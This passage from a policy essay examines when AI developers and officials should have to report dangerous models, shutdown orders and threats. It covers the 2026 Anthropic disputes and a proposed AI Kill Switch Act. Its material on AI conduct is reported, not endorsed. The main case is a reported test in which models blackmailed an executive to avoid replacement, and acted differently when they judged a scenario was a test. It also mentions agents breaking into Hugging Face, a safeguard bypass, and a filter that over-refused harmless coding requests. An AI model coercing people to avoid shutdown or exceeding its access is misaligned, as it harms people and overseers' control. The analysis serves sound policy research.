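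The most prominent case so far suggests otherwise, since OpenAI gave its first warning about Astra less than two months after the order. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its own safety policy required safeguards at the Critical level, so it would have found it difficult to stay silent. A less closely watched company might stay silent, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

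Anthropic also could not have known in advance what consequences its warnings would have. A company can plan for a fixed, modest duty in a written rule, but an unpredictable response is much more discouraging, even if it is usually mild. To return to the invented numbers, suppose a company gains 10 by speaking, but loses 2 nine times out of ten and 200 the tenth time. Its average loss is 21.8, more than twice what it gains, so it keeps quiet. A rule that fixed the loss at 2 would give it a reason to speak, as long as the government did not then use the announcement to justify much harsher measures.

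## Should a threat to shut down a model or cut off access trigger duties?

A capability claim gives people information, whereas someone who threatens a shutdown is trying to make another party do something. If that party complies, the model keeps running and outsiders may never hear about the threat. This is a good reason to make some threats reportable, but it matters who is threatening whom. Governments can threaten developers with orders and penalties, developers can threaten customers who rely on them, and in experiments some models have threatened the people who were about to replace them.

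### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025, under usage rules written for the government. That September, according to the company's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

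On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

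Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's directive to the agencies (Fortune, 2026). Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and switch suppliers, as long as it did so lawfully (Lin, 2026). In her final ruling in August, she found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

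Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns "adversaries" who might compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers any person who might. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

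That second law also required the Pentagon to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. The Pentagon did neither, and the majority excused this because a response would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If other courts take the same view, a duty to give notice will protect companies very little, since officials can nearly always say they had already made up their minds. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

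Hegseth could withdraw the Pentagon's business and that of its contractors, but he could not switch Claude off, and Anthropic's other customers kept using it. Any customer may threaten to buy elsewhere unless it gets better terms, and a law that made officials report every hard negotiation would produce a lot of useless paperwork. But the Pentagon also used a power that ordinary customers don't have. If any part of this dispute should have triggered a report, it was the threat to use that power.

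### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

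The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, defending the administration, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said the government had presented its evidence only verbally, and that the evidence showed a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor, already known flaws.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to restrict access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes the research firm Gartner as saying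 that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a notice takes effect immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners from all countries. It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. The public could examine these arguments only because Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

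Anthropic later tested how dangerous the bypass was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write one working exploit demonstration, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model.

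On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including that it look for security problems and deal with them itself.

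Anthropic also publicly committed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. The government therefore obtained promises about future models by restricting two current ones, although some of this continued existing work and can't be credited to the order.

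### Should the power have a standard?

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's legal theory plausible but calls the letter "standardless". The letter rested on disputed technical facts and followed months of personal hostility. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. A developer could not tell from the letter which flaw would get its model banned or what fix would get the ban lifted. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standard and the procedure. Days before the order, Amodei had similarly argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

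Officials can reply that a precise standard may be out of date within months, and that publishing their evidence would help attackers. These are good reasons to keep technical details secret for a while, but they don't explain why Anthropic received no detailed written evidence. It already had the model and needed to know what to fix.

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado proposes a procedure closer to the one for software flaws. The government would describe the problem to the developer in confidence and set a fixed period for repairing it. Officials would restrict the model only if the repair failed, and the developer could appeal. Officials would also have to show that people could not get the same capability from an openly published or foreign model. On Anthropic's evidence, the June order would have failed that test.

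The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and even that the June order may have been legitimate. It recommends that Congress subject any such power to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

Disclosure would be the quickest of these. The appeals court ruled on the Pentagon's designation 205 days after Anthropic received notice, whereas the June controls lasted 18 days. Judges can issue temporary orders sooner, as Lin did, but a short restriction may well end before they decide whether it was lawful. A congressional override could be even slower because, as with the War Powers Resolution, Congress would normally have to pass a measure that the president could veto. Congress would have more control if restrictions expired automatically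 unless it renewed them.

### Should officials have to report a threatened order?

The Center for American Progress would require disclosure for "any attempts to restrict an AI model". That wording could cover threats as well as orders, and there is good reason to include both, because a successful threat leaves much less evidence than a failed one. If Anthropic had taken its models down within the 90 minutes, the Commerce Department would not have needed to send a letter. Bloomberg would then have had nothing to publish, and lawyers would have had no licence requirement to challenge. Anthropic could have told customers that it was doing maintenance.

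An implicit threat may already have influenced OpenAI, which staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the June order against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress calls that order an implicit threat to every developer. If it is, officials no longer need to make explicit threats, and a duty to report only those would not cover the pressure on OpenAI. A duty to report requests to delay or restrict a release would. We know about this request because OpenAI disclosed it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly, but a more cautious company might have said nothing.

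The best objection is that warnings are useful in regulation. An inspector who says "repair this by Monday or I'll close the site" often gets the repair without closing anything. If every warning meant a report to Congress, officials might give fewer warnings and go straight to orders. If the warnings became public, attackers could also learn that a model has a flaw before the developer has fixed it.

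A confidential report shortly after the threat would avoid most of these problems. It would not delay the response to an emergency, even one with a 90-minute deadline, and an official with a good reason for the threat would have little trouble explaining it. The official should have to file the report, because a company that has just given in to a threat may be afraid to. Companies would still need legal permission to tell Congress or a court themselves, in case the official didn't file.

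A written record would also help a company that wanted to sue. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of legal action against private companies to suppress views they dislike. That protection is hard to use if the threat came by telephone and nobody kept a note. However, officials could describe threats as friendly suggestions, much as presidents have avoided describing military operations as "hostilities". A reporting duty would therefore work best when an official has named a legal power or a deadline, and it would miss some threats that name neither.

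### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the government an explicit power to shut models down. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and is sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It covers companies that sell access to an AI system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices.

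With a price threshold, whether a model qualifies depends partly on the market price of computing. The imaginary training run from earlier, which used 100,000 chips for 29 days, takes about 69.6 million chip-hours. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million and the model would qualify. At $1.40, the same run would cost about $97 million and the model would not qualify, although it would be just as capable. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions every year and could correct this then.

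Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to DHS within 15 days. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a model down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
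- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and warn users as soon as practicable. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but a request to the Secretary would not suspend the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that ignored an order for 18 days, the length of the June controls, could owe up to $360 million.

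The bill's trigger only partly depends on deployment. A company that offers no model to outsiders is not covered, however dangerous its internal models are. But once a company is covered, the definition of an incident does not require the model to be on sale. If a developer's unreleased model hid its actions from a monitor during ordinary coding work, DHS could probably act, provided the model had cost enough to develop. The developer might argue that the bill covers only the technology it sells, and Congress could settle this by naming internal models in the text.

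The exception for testing is clearer. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says that the bill ignores anything that happens during structured testing, so an event like the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not count, even though the sponsors cited it as a reason for the bill. They also cited the June order, but DHS could not have issued it under this bill. A researcher who gets a model to find software flaws has not caused any of the four incidents. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have occurred.

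This requirement would make threats under the bill less effective. A developer that had suffered no incident would know that DHS could not lawfully carry out a threat to shut down its model. But the Commerce Department would keep its export powers, so officials could threaten to use those instead. The Secretary would have to report every order to Congress, but if a developer gave in to a threat, there would be no order to report.

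The shutdown mechanism could also attract threats from other people. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin of the security company Guardrail Technologies supports the idea in principle but warns that criminals might steal the switch, hold it for ransom or fake a shutdown order. He adds that switching a model off does nothing about a break-in the model has already carried out.

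### When developers threaten to withdraw a service

A developer usually runs its model on machines it controls, so it can pressure customers by threatening to cut off their access. In August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular coding tool. It proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, 76 days after the announcement. SpaceX also owns a competing AI developer, so OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI announced a decision and, as far as the public knows, demanded nothing in exchange for continued access. Its notice was therefore not a shutdown threat in the sense used here, although Cursor's users had to prepare for the same loss of access.

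Altman came closer to making a threat in May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating the AI Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply but might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. European lawmakers had good reason to want to know which rules might drive a company away, and a company must be free to tell them. A duty triggered by such a remark would mostly burden lobbying, and it would give officials no information beyond what the press had already reported.

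Governments also worry about developers that haven't threatened anyone. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and lawful. Raul (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, says the armed forces had relied on Claude for missions in Venezuela and Iran. Raul signed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the reliance he describes makes the Pentagon's worry easier to understand.

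American law restricts the withdrawal of other services that people depend on. Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a telephone carrier may not discontinue, reduce or impair service to a community until the Federal Communications Commission has certified that this will not harm the public's present or future convenience and necessity. The planned withdrawal triggers the duty, whether or not the carrier has threatened anyone. The rule protects communities, so a carrier can still disconnect an individual customer who doesn't pay.

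Supporters of a similar rule for AI would first point out that replacing a model takes time. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, even though it wanted to stop using it. Fable 5's users got no warning. They had only had the model for three days and could still use Anthropic's other models, but Maldonado notes that British lawmakers said the users included hospitals. A hospital that had built its systems around one model for two years would be much worse off.

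A threat to cut off access is stronger when the customer has less time to switch. Suppose a hospital group needs 60 days to move to another model and would lose $1 million for each day without one. If the developer threatens to cut it off in 5 days, the group faces 55 days without a model and would pay up to $55 million to avoid them. If the law requires 60 days' notice, the developer can still end service, but the group has time to move, so the threat loses most of its force.

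Opponents would say that a company should be able to choose its customers. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance depended on that freedom. A developer also shouldn't have to wait 60 days to cut off a customer who is using its model to attack banks. A duty to keep serving customers was easier to defend for telephone companies, because they were often the only provider in a town. Several companies sell frontier models, so a careful customer can keep a second supplier ready. Fewer customers may do that if the law guarantees them time to switch.

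These objections are strong against a rule that requires a regulator's permission, especially for customers who can switch easily. They are weaker against a notice period for hospitals, power companies and others whose failure would endanger the public, with exceptions for misuse, security emergencies and government orders. A notice period is also easier to apply than a duty to report threats, because nobody has to decide whether a tense commercial negotiation included a threat. Reporting threats to a regulator would still help if a developer threatened to ignore the notice period, or if so many essential services used the same model that they could not all switch at once.

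### When a model makes the threat

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants in a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a variant that asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 7% of those where it concluded that it was not. Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models almost never do this, though newer models are also better at recognising tests. Neither the state laws, which exempt tests designed to provoke the behaviour, nor the AI Kill Switch Act treats such a result as a reportable incident. That seems sensible, since researchers might otherwise stop looking for this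 behaviour. If a model blackmailed a real engineer to avoid being shut down, the Kill Switch Act would probably cover it as interference with a shutdown instruction. The state laws might not, because the only incidents they cover without requiring harm involve deception, and a model can blackmail someone without deceiving anyone.

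## How could a trigger be written?

A few words about harm and deception determine whether anyone would have to report a model that blackmailed an engineer. Anyone who drafts a new trigger has to specify what event starts the duty, what evidence is enough, who receives the report, how soon it is due, and what happens next.

### The five parts of a trigger

The event that triggers a duty can be something people count or something they judge. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three measures: the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, and the estimated risk. Developers can easily measure computing power, and even forecast it before training, but it is a poor guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide. An estimate of the risk itself, such as the chance that a model helps terrorists obtain a biological weapon, would be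 ideal, but such estimates are still unreliable, and a company could make one artificially low. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power to pick out models that need attention, and capabilities to decide which need more safeguards. As with military notices, a fixed number leaves less to argue about than a judgement, but it goes out of date sooner.

Evidence of a capability usually comes from tests, most of which are much easier than the real task. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but Karnofsky argues that its developer should assume a strong possibility of danger, because no better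 test would exist. Limit evals are expensive, so developers could start with cheaper tests of skills that the hard task requires. A model that fails those would presumably fail the hard task too.

How strong the evidence must be depends on the duty it triggers. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones. The test is accurate enough for a confidential notice, but a ban on all 28 would stop 19 harmless models.

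Public notice lets researchers check a company's statements but also informs attackers and rivals. Confidential notice avoids that risk, but it is useful only if the office that receives it has competent staff, and the public can't tell whether they have acted on it. It also won't achieve much if an official has threatened the developer and the notice goes to that official's own department.

A short deadline produces early but unreliable reports. Anthropic's staff, for example, at first overestimated Mythos Preview's contributions to their research. A long deadline gives the developer time to investigate, but the danger may spread in the meantime. Lawmakers could ask for a few basic facts within three days and a full account two weeks later, though this would mean more paperwork for everyone.

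After receiving a report, the authority might simply file it, repeat the developer's test, or order the developer to hold the model back. Companies can plan for an automatic consequence, but it will sometimes fall on harmless models. Officials who decide case by case can spare those models, though companies then can't predict the result. A severe consequence also gives developers a reason to dispute whether the triggering event happened, just as American presidents have disputed whether military operations counted as "hostilities" to avoid the 60-day limit.

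### A framework for acting early

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight questions for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from several countries. The possible outcomes are escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which passes on information or offers help; and no action.

After confirming that AI helped cause the incident, officials check for three conditions. Any one of them leads to escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm:

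- An AI system has given someone expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has stolen the weights of a model that would significantly help people do harm if it had no safeguards, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system.

Officials don't wait for harm in these cases because the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require a government to report any case of smallpox, for example, without first judging how serious the outbreak is. The American state laws generally apply to theft only after it has led to harm.

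Most other incidents have to pass a severity test with five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Officials rate each type of harm separately, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to privacy, and escalate the incident if any one reaches either of the top two levels. This threshold is therefore clearer than the EU's "serious" harm and lower than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. A less severe incident can still escalate if it is spreading across borders or has done permanent damage that affects other countries.

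Officials also assess small incidents together if they share a cause and happen within about 30 days of each other for a technical fault, 60 days for similar uses of AI, or 90 days for similar behaviour in different models.

A near miss leads to an international alert if the harm would have been severe or catastrophic and the same weakness could affect other developers or countries, but not if the flaw affects only one system. In January 2026, for example, security researchers got into an exposed database on a platform for AI agents in under three minutes. They found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to handle money. Because they reported the flaw responsibly, it did little damage, but other platforms might have had the same weakness.

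Gomez and colleagues tried their draft on ten cases. Five escalated, two led to alerts and three to no action. They chose the cases partly to expose weaknesses, so these proportions are a poor guide to how busy a real office would be. The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm. One case involved a wave of sexualised deepfakes, some showing children, and another involved chatbot users with signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Neither case reached the severe level for any single type of harm, and both escalated only because they crossed borders.

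Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU's rules for using legal terms that nobody can test quickly, such as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Their own conditions are also somewhat hard to test, since people may disagree about what counts as "expert-level" help. EU rules for computer failures at financial firms are easier to apply because they use thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

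Lawmakers could copy the framework's structure for a domestic rule: a short list of events to report at once, a severity test for most others, and a lighter notice for near misses. They would want lower thresholds, because telling one regulator is a much smaller step than mobilising several governments. They would also need to add new events, since neither a public claim nor a worrying test result is an incident. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend tracing how each kind of incident unfolds and working out who could see what at each stage. This would help lawmakers avoid placing a duty to report on someone who can't see the event and so can't report it.

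### What does the US Constitution allow?

The First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. Courts treat duties to report information to an agency, duties to publish it, and bans on publishing it quite differently.

A duty to report facts to an agency is usually the easiest to defend. Companies routinely send regulators accident reports and test results, and a confidential report doesn't require them to say anything publicly. Lawmakers should still be careful about what they ask for. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined contested categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A developer might similarly object to being asked whether its model threatens democracy, but it would struggle to object to reporting that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 simulated attacks.

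Courts scrutinise a duty to publish more closely. *Zauderer* (1985) allows the government to require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. The stricter test in *Central Hudson* (1980) requires a rule to directly serve a substantial government interest without burdening more speech than necessary. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that a law's chances of being upheld can vary greatly depending on which test a judge chooses. That choice has become harder to predict since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to disclose information about their services.

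A lawsuit by the AI company xAI may clarify how this applies to AI. xAI wants to block a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal sided with the state in an early ruling in March. xAI appealed. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state's attorney general replied that facts that help consumers choose a model are "classic commercial speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, supports the law and argues that courts should review laws requiring accurate product information less strictly.

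The attorney general's argument is less convincing for an unreleased model, because consumers can't choose it yet. A state that wanted developers to publish test results for unreleased models would have to justify the requirement on public safety grounds, and a judge might then apply a stricter legal standard. Requiring confidential reports to an agency instead would avoid much of this problem.

A ban on publishing is the hardest to defend. It is a prior restraint, and under the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

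*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a law classifying AI research as secret would probably be a prior restraint of this kind, and that the government would need hard evidence of danger to enforce it. It was written before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the government has more evidence now, though still far less than it had about hydrogen bombs.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about a law that requires approval before a developer releases a model. Courts treat licensing as a milder form of prior restraint. They generally accept it if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify each refusal. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not model weights, which only give instructions to a machine.

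The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, takes a broader view of what the Constitution protects. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software by arguing that code is speech, and it thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules, but is especially suspicious of controls that officials impose without clear and fair standards. The June 2026 order looks weak by that measure and by Mark and Scher's.

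### Would an agency need new powers?

A federal rule that respects free speech could still fail because Congress never authorised it. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle a question of major economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models is a major question, and they find no agency with the power to do it.

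The closest existing power is in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. It lets the president require companies to provide information, and President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order on AI. Nobody challenged that order in court before President Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher argue that even if the act allows a duty to report large training runs, it would not let officials restrict a model's release. An administration might therefore try to require notices without a new law, at some legal risk, but it would need a new law to restrict releases. States can act without permission from Congress, though Congress can override them.

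Even with new powers, an agency would be slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies identical questions must also get its form approved. On Mark and Scher's schedule, the steps before the last review take 208 days and that review takes another 60. By comparison, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after internal use began.

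Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. But public comment lets companies and outside experts point out mistakes, which are likely in rules about a new technology. Congress could write the first version of a reporting duty into the law itself and let the agency skip these steps only when it updates numbers or tests.

### Three draft rules

The drafts below assume that Congress has created an AI authority to receive reports.

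- **Claim rule.** A developer must send the authority its existing test results within five days if it publicly claims or demonstrates that a model could help cause serious harm and the model is not yet generally available. The authority keeps the results confidential and may ask questions, but may not delay the model.
- **Capability rule.** A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must test it for a published list of dangerous capabilities before staff outside the training team use it. If the model has one of them, or the developer cannot rule that out, it must tell the authority in confidence within 72 hours. The authority may repeat the test.
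- **Threat rule.** An official who tells a developer to restrict a model, and names a deadline or a legal power, must report this in confidence to an independent inspector within 48 hours. So must a developer that tells an essential service to meet a demand or lose access. Neither has to wait for a reply before acting.

Under the claim rule, OpenAI would probably have had to submit its GPT-2 results by 19 February 2019, although the misuse OpenAI predicted had not appeared by the time of full release. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview would have been due on 12 April 2026, 47 days after internal use began. The rule's wording, "not yet generally available", covers Mythos Preview, whereas a rule for models that nobody outside the company could use would have missed it, because partners already had access. OpenAI would have had to report on Astra by 12 August, 22 days before the rollout.

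The claim rule is also the most open to a free-speech challenge. It burdens a developer only if the developer says a particular thing, and courts are suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content. The government could reply that advertisers already need evidence for what they say about their products. That argument would be more convincing for boasts to customers than for warnings to the public.

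The capability rule would not have applied to GPT-2, which took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. For Mythos Preview, assuming it was above the threshold and Anthropic had its results when internal use began, the notice would have been due on 27 February, 39 days before the public announcement. For Astra, the timing depends on the rule's words "cannot rule that out". OpenAI said almost exactly this on 7 August, so the notice would have been due by 10 August at the latest. If the rule had required a confirmed result, and OpenAI confirmed the Critical level only on the day it said so publicly, the notice could have arrived on 4 September, a day after the rollout began.

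The threat rule would have applied to the June order if officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its models down, as unnamed sources told Axios. If they gave that warning on the day of the letter, their report would have been due on 14 June, two days before Bloomberg published the letter. If they sent the letter without warning, the rule would not have covered it, so a better draft would include orders as well as threats.

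None of the rules would have covered the Cursor notice. OpenAI made no claim about a dangerous capability and, as far as anyone knows, made no demand. A coding tool is also not an essential service. That seems right, since Cursor had 76 days to prepare. But a hospital that lost access overnight, without any demand, would need a required notice period instead.

| Rule | Catches | Misses | Catches needlessly |
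|---|---|---|---|
| Claim rule | Astra, 22 days before rollout; Mythos Preview, after 47 days of internal use | The June order; the Cursor notice; dangerous models that developers keep quiet about | GPT-2, in hindsight; boasts about ordinary models |
| Capability rule | Mythos Preview, 39 days before the announcement; Astra, at least 24 days before rollout | GPT-2; the June order; the Cursor notice; dangerous models trained with less computation | Models that do well in tests but could do little real damage |
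| Threat rule | The June order, if officials threatened Anthropic first | GPT-2, Mythos Preview and Astra; the Cursor notice; orders without a warning | Routine warnings that lead to a quick repair |

### Leaks, overload and missing tests

A report on how well a model attacks power grids would interest attackers, and an authority that held such reports from every developer would be a tempting target. The authority could reduce this risk by collecting less. Developers might send only the name of the test and the score, and keep the detailed records on their own premises, where officials could read them. They could also send a hash of the full record, as Anthropic did with its unpublished flaw reports, so that officials could detect any later changes. The authority would also need to protect the reports from disclosure through public-records requests. American law already exempts trade secrets,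 but Mark and Scher want agencies to state that the exemption covers what developers submit.

Developers may also send too many reports if the law penalizes omissions but not unnecessary reports. If ten developers each tested a new version every week, and one test in five left some doubt, the authority would receive about 104 notices a year. It could manage two a week, but not hundreds. Gomez and colleagues warn that acting on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and reduce trust in the process, while waiting can let harm spread. The authority could require a new notice only when a result is clearly worse than the last one reported, and let developers combine the rest in a quarterly summary. These summaries might hide a slow deterioration, so officials would have to compare each one with those before it.

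The capability rule makes testing compulsory because a developer could otherwise avoid the duty by not testing. A developer could still run the tests badly, for instance by giving the model too little time or poor tools. Karnofsky notes that vaguely worded capabilities leave test designers a lot of room for interpretation. The authority would therefore have to publish specific tests and repeat some of them itself. It could also treat an untested model as if it had every capability on the list. Developers would then gain nothing by skipping the tests, but the rule would be hard on a small company that couldn't afford them, unless the authority ran them at public expense.

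Developers will also be more willing to look for problems if finding one doesn't get them into trouble. The law could rule out fines for a problem that a developer reports promptly and honestly, while keeping heavy fines for concealment. This protection should not cover carelessness that caused the problem, or a company could leave its weights unprotected and escape punishment by reporting the theft. Employees who know that their company has decided not to report a test result need protection too. California's law already protects whistleblowers, as Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance* (2025) notes. Any promise the authority made would also have to bind other agencies, because a developer would have little reason to report early if the Commerce Department could use the same report to justify an export order.
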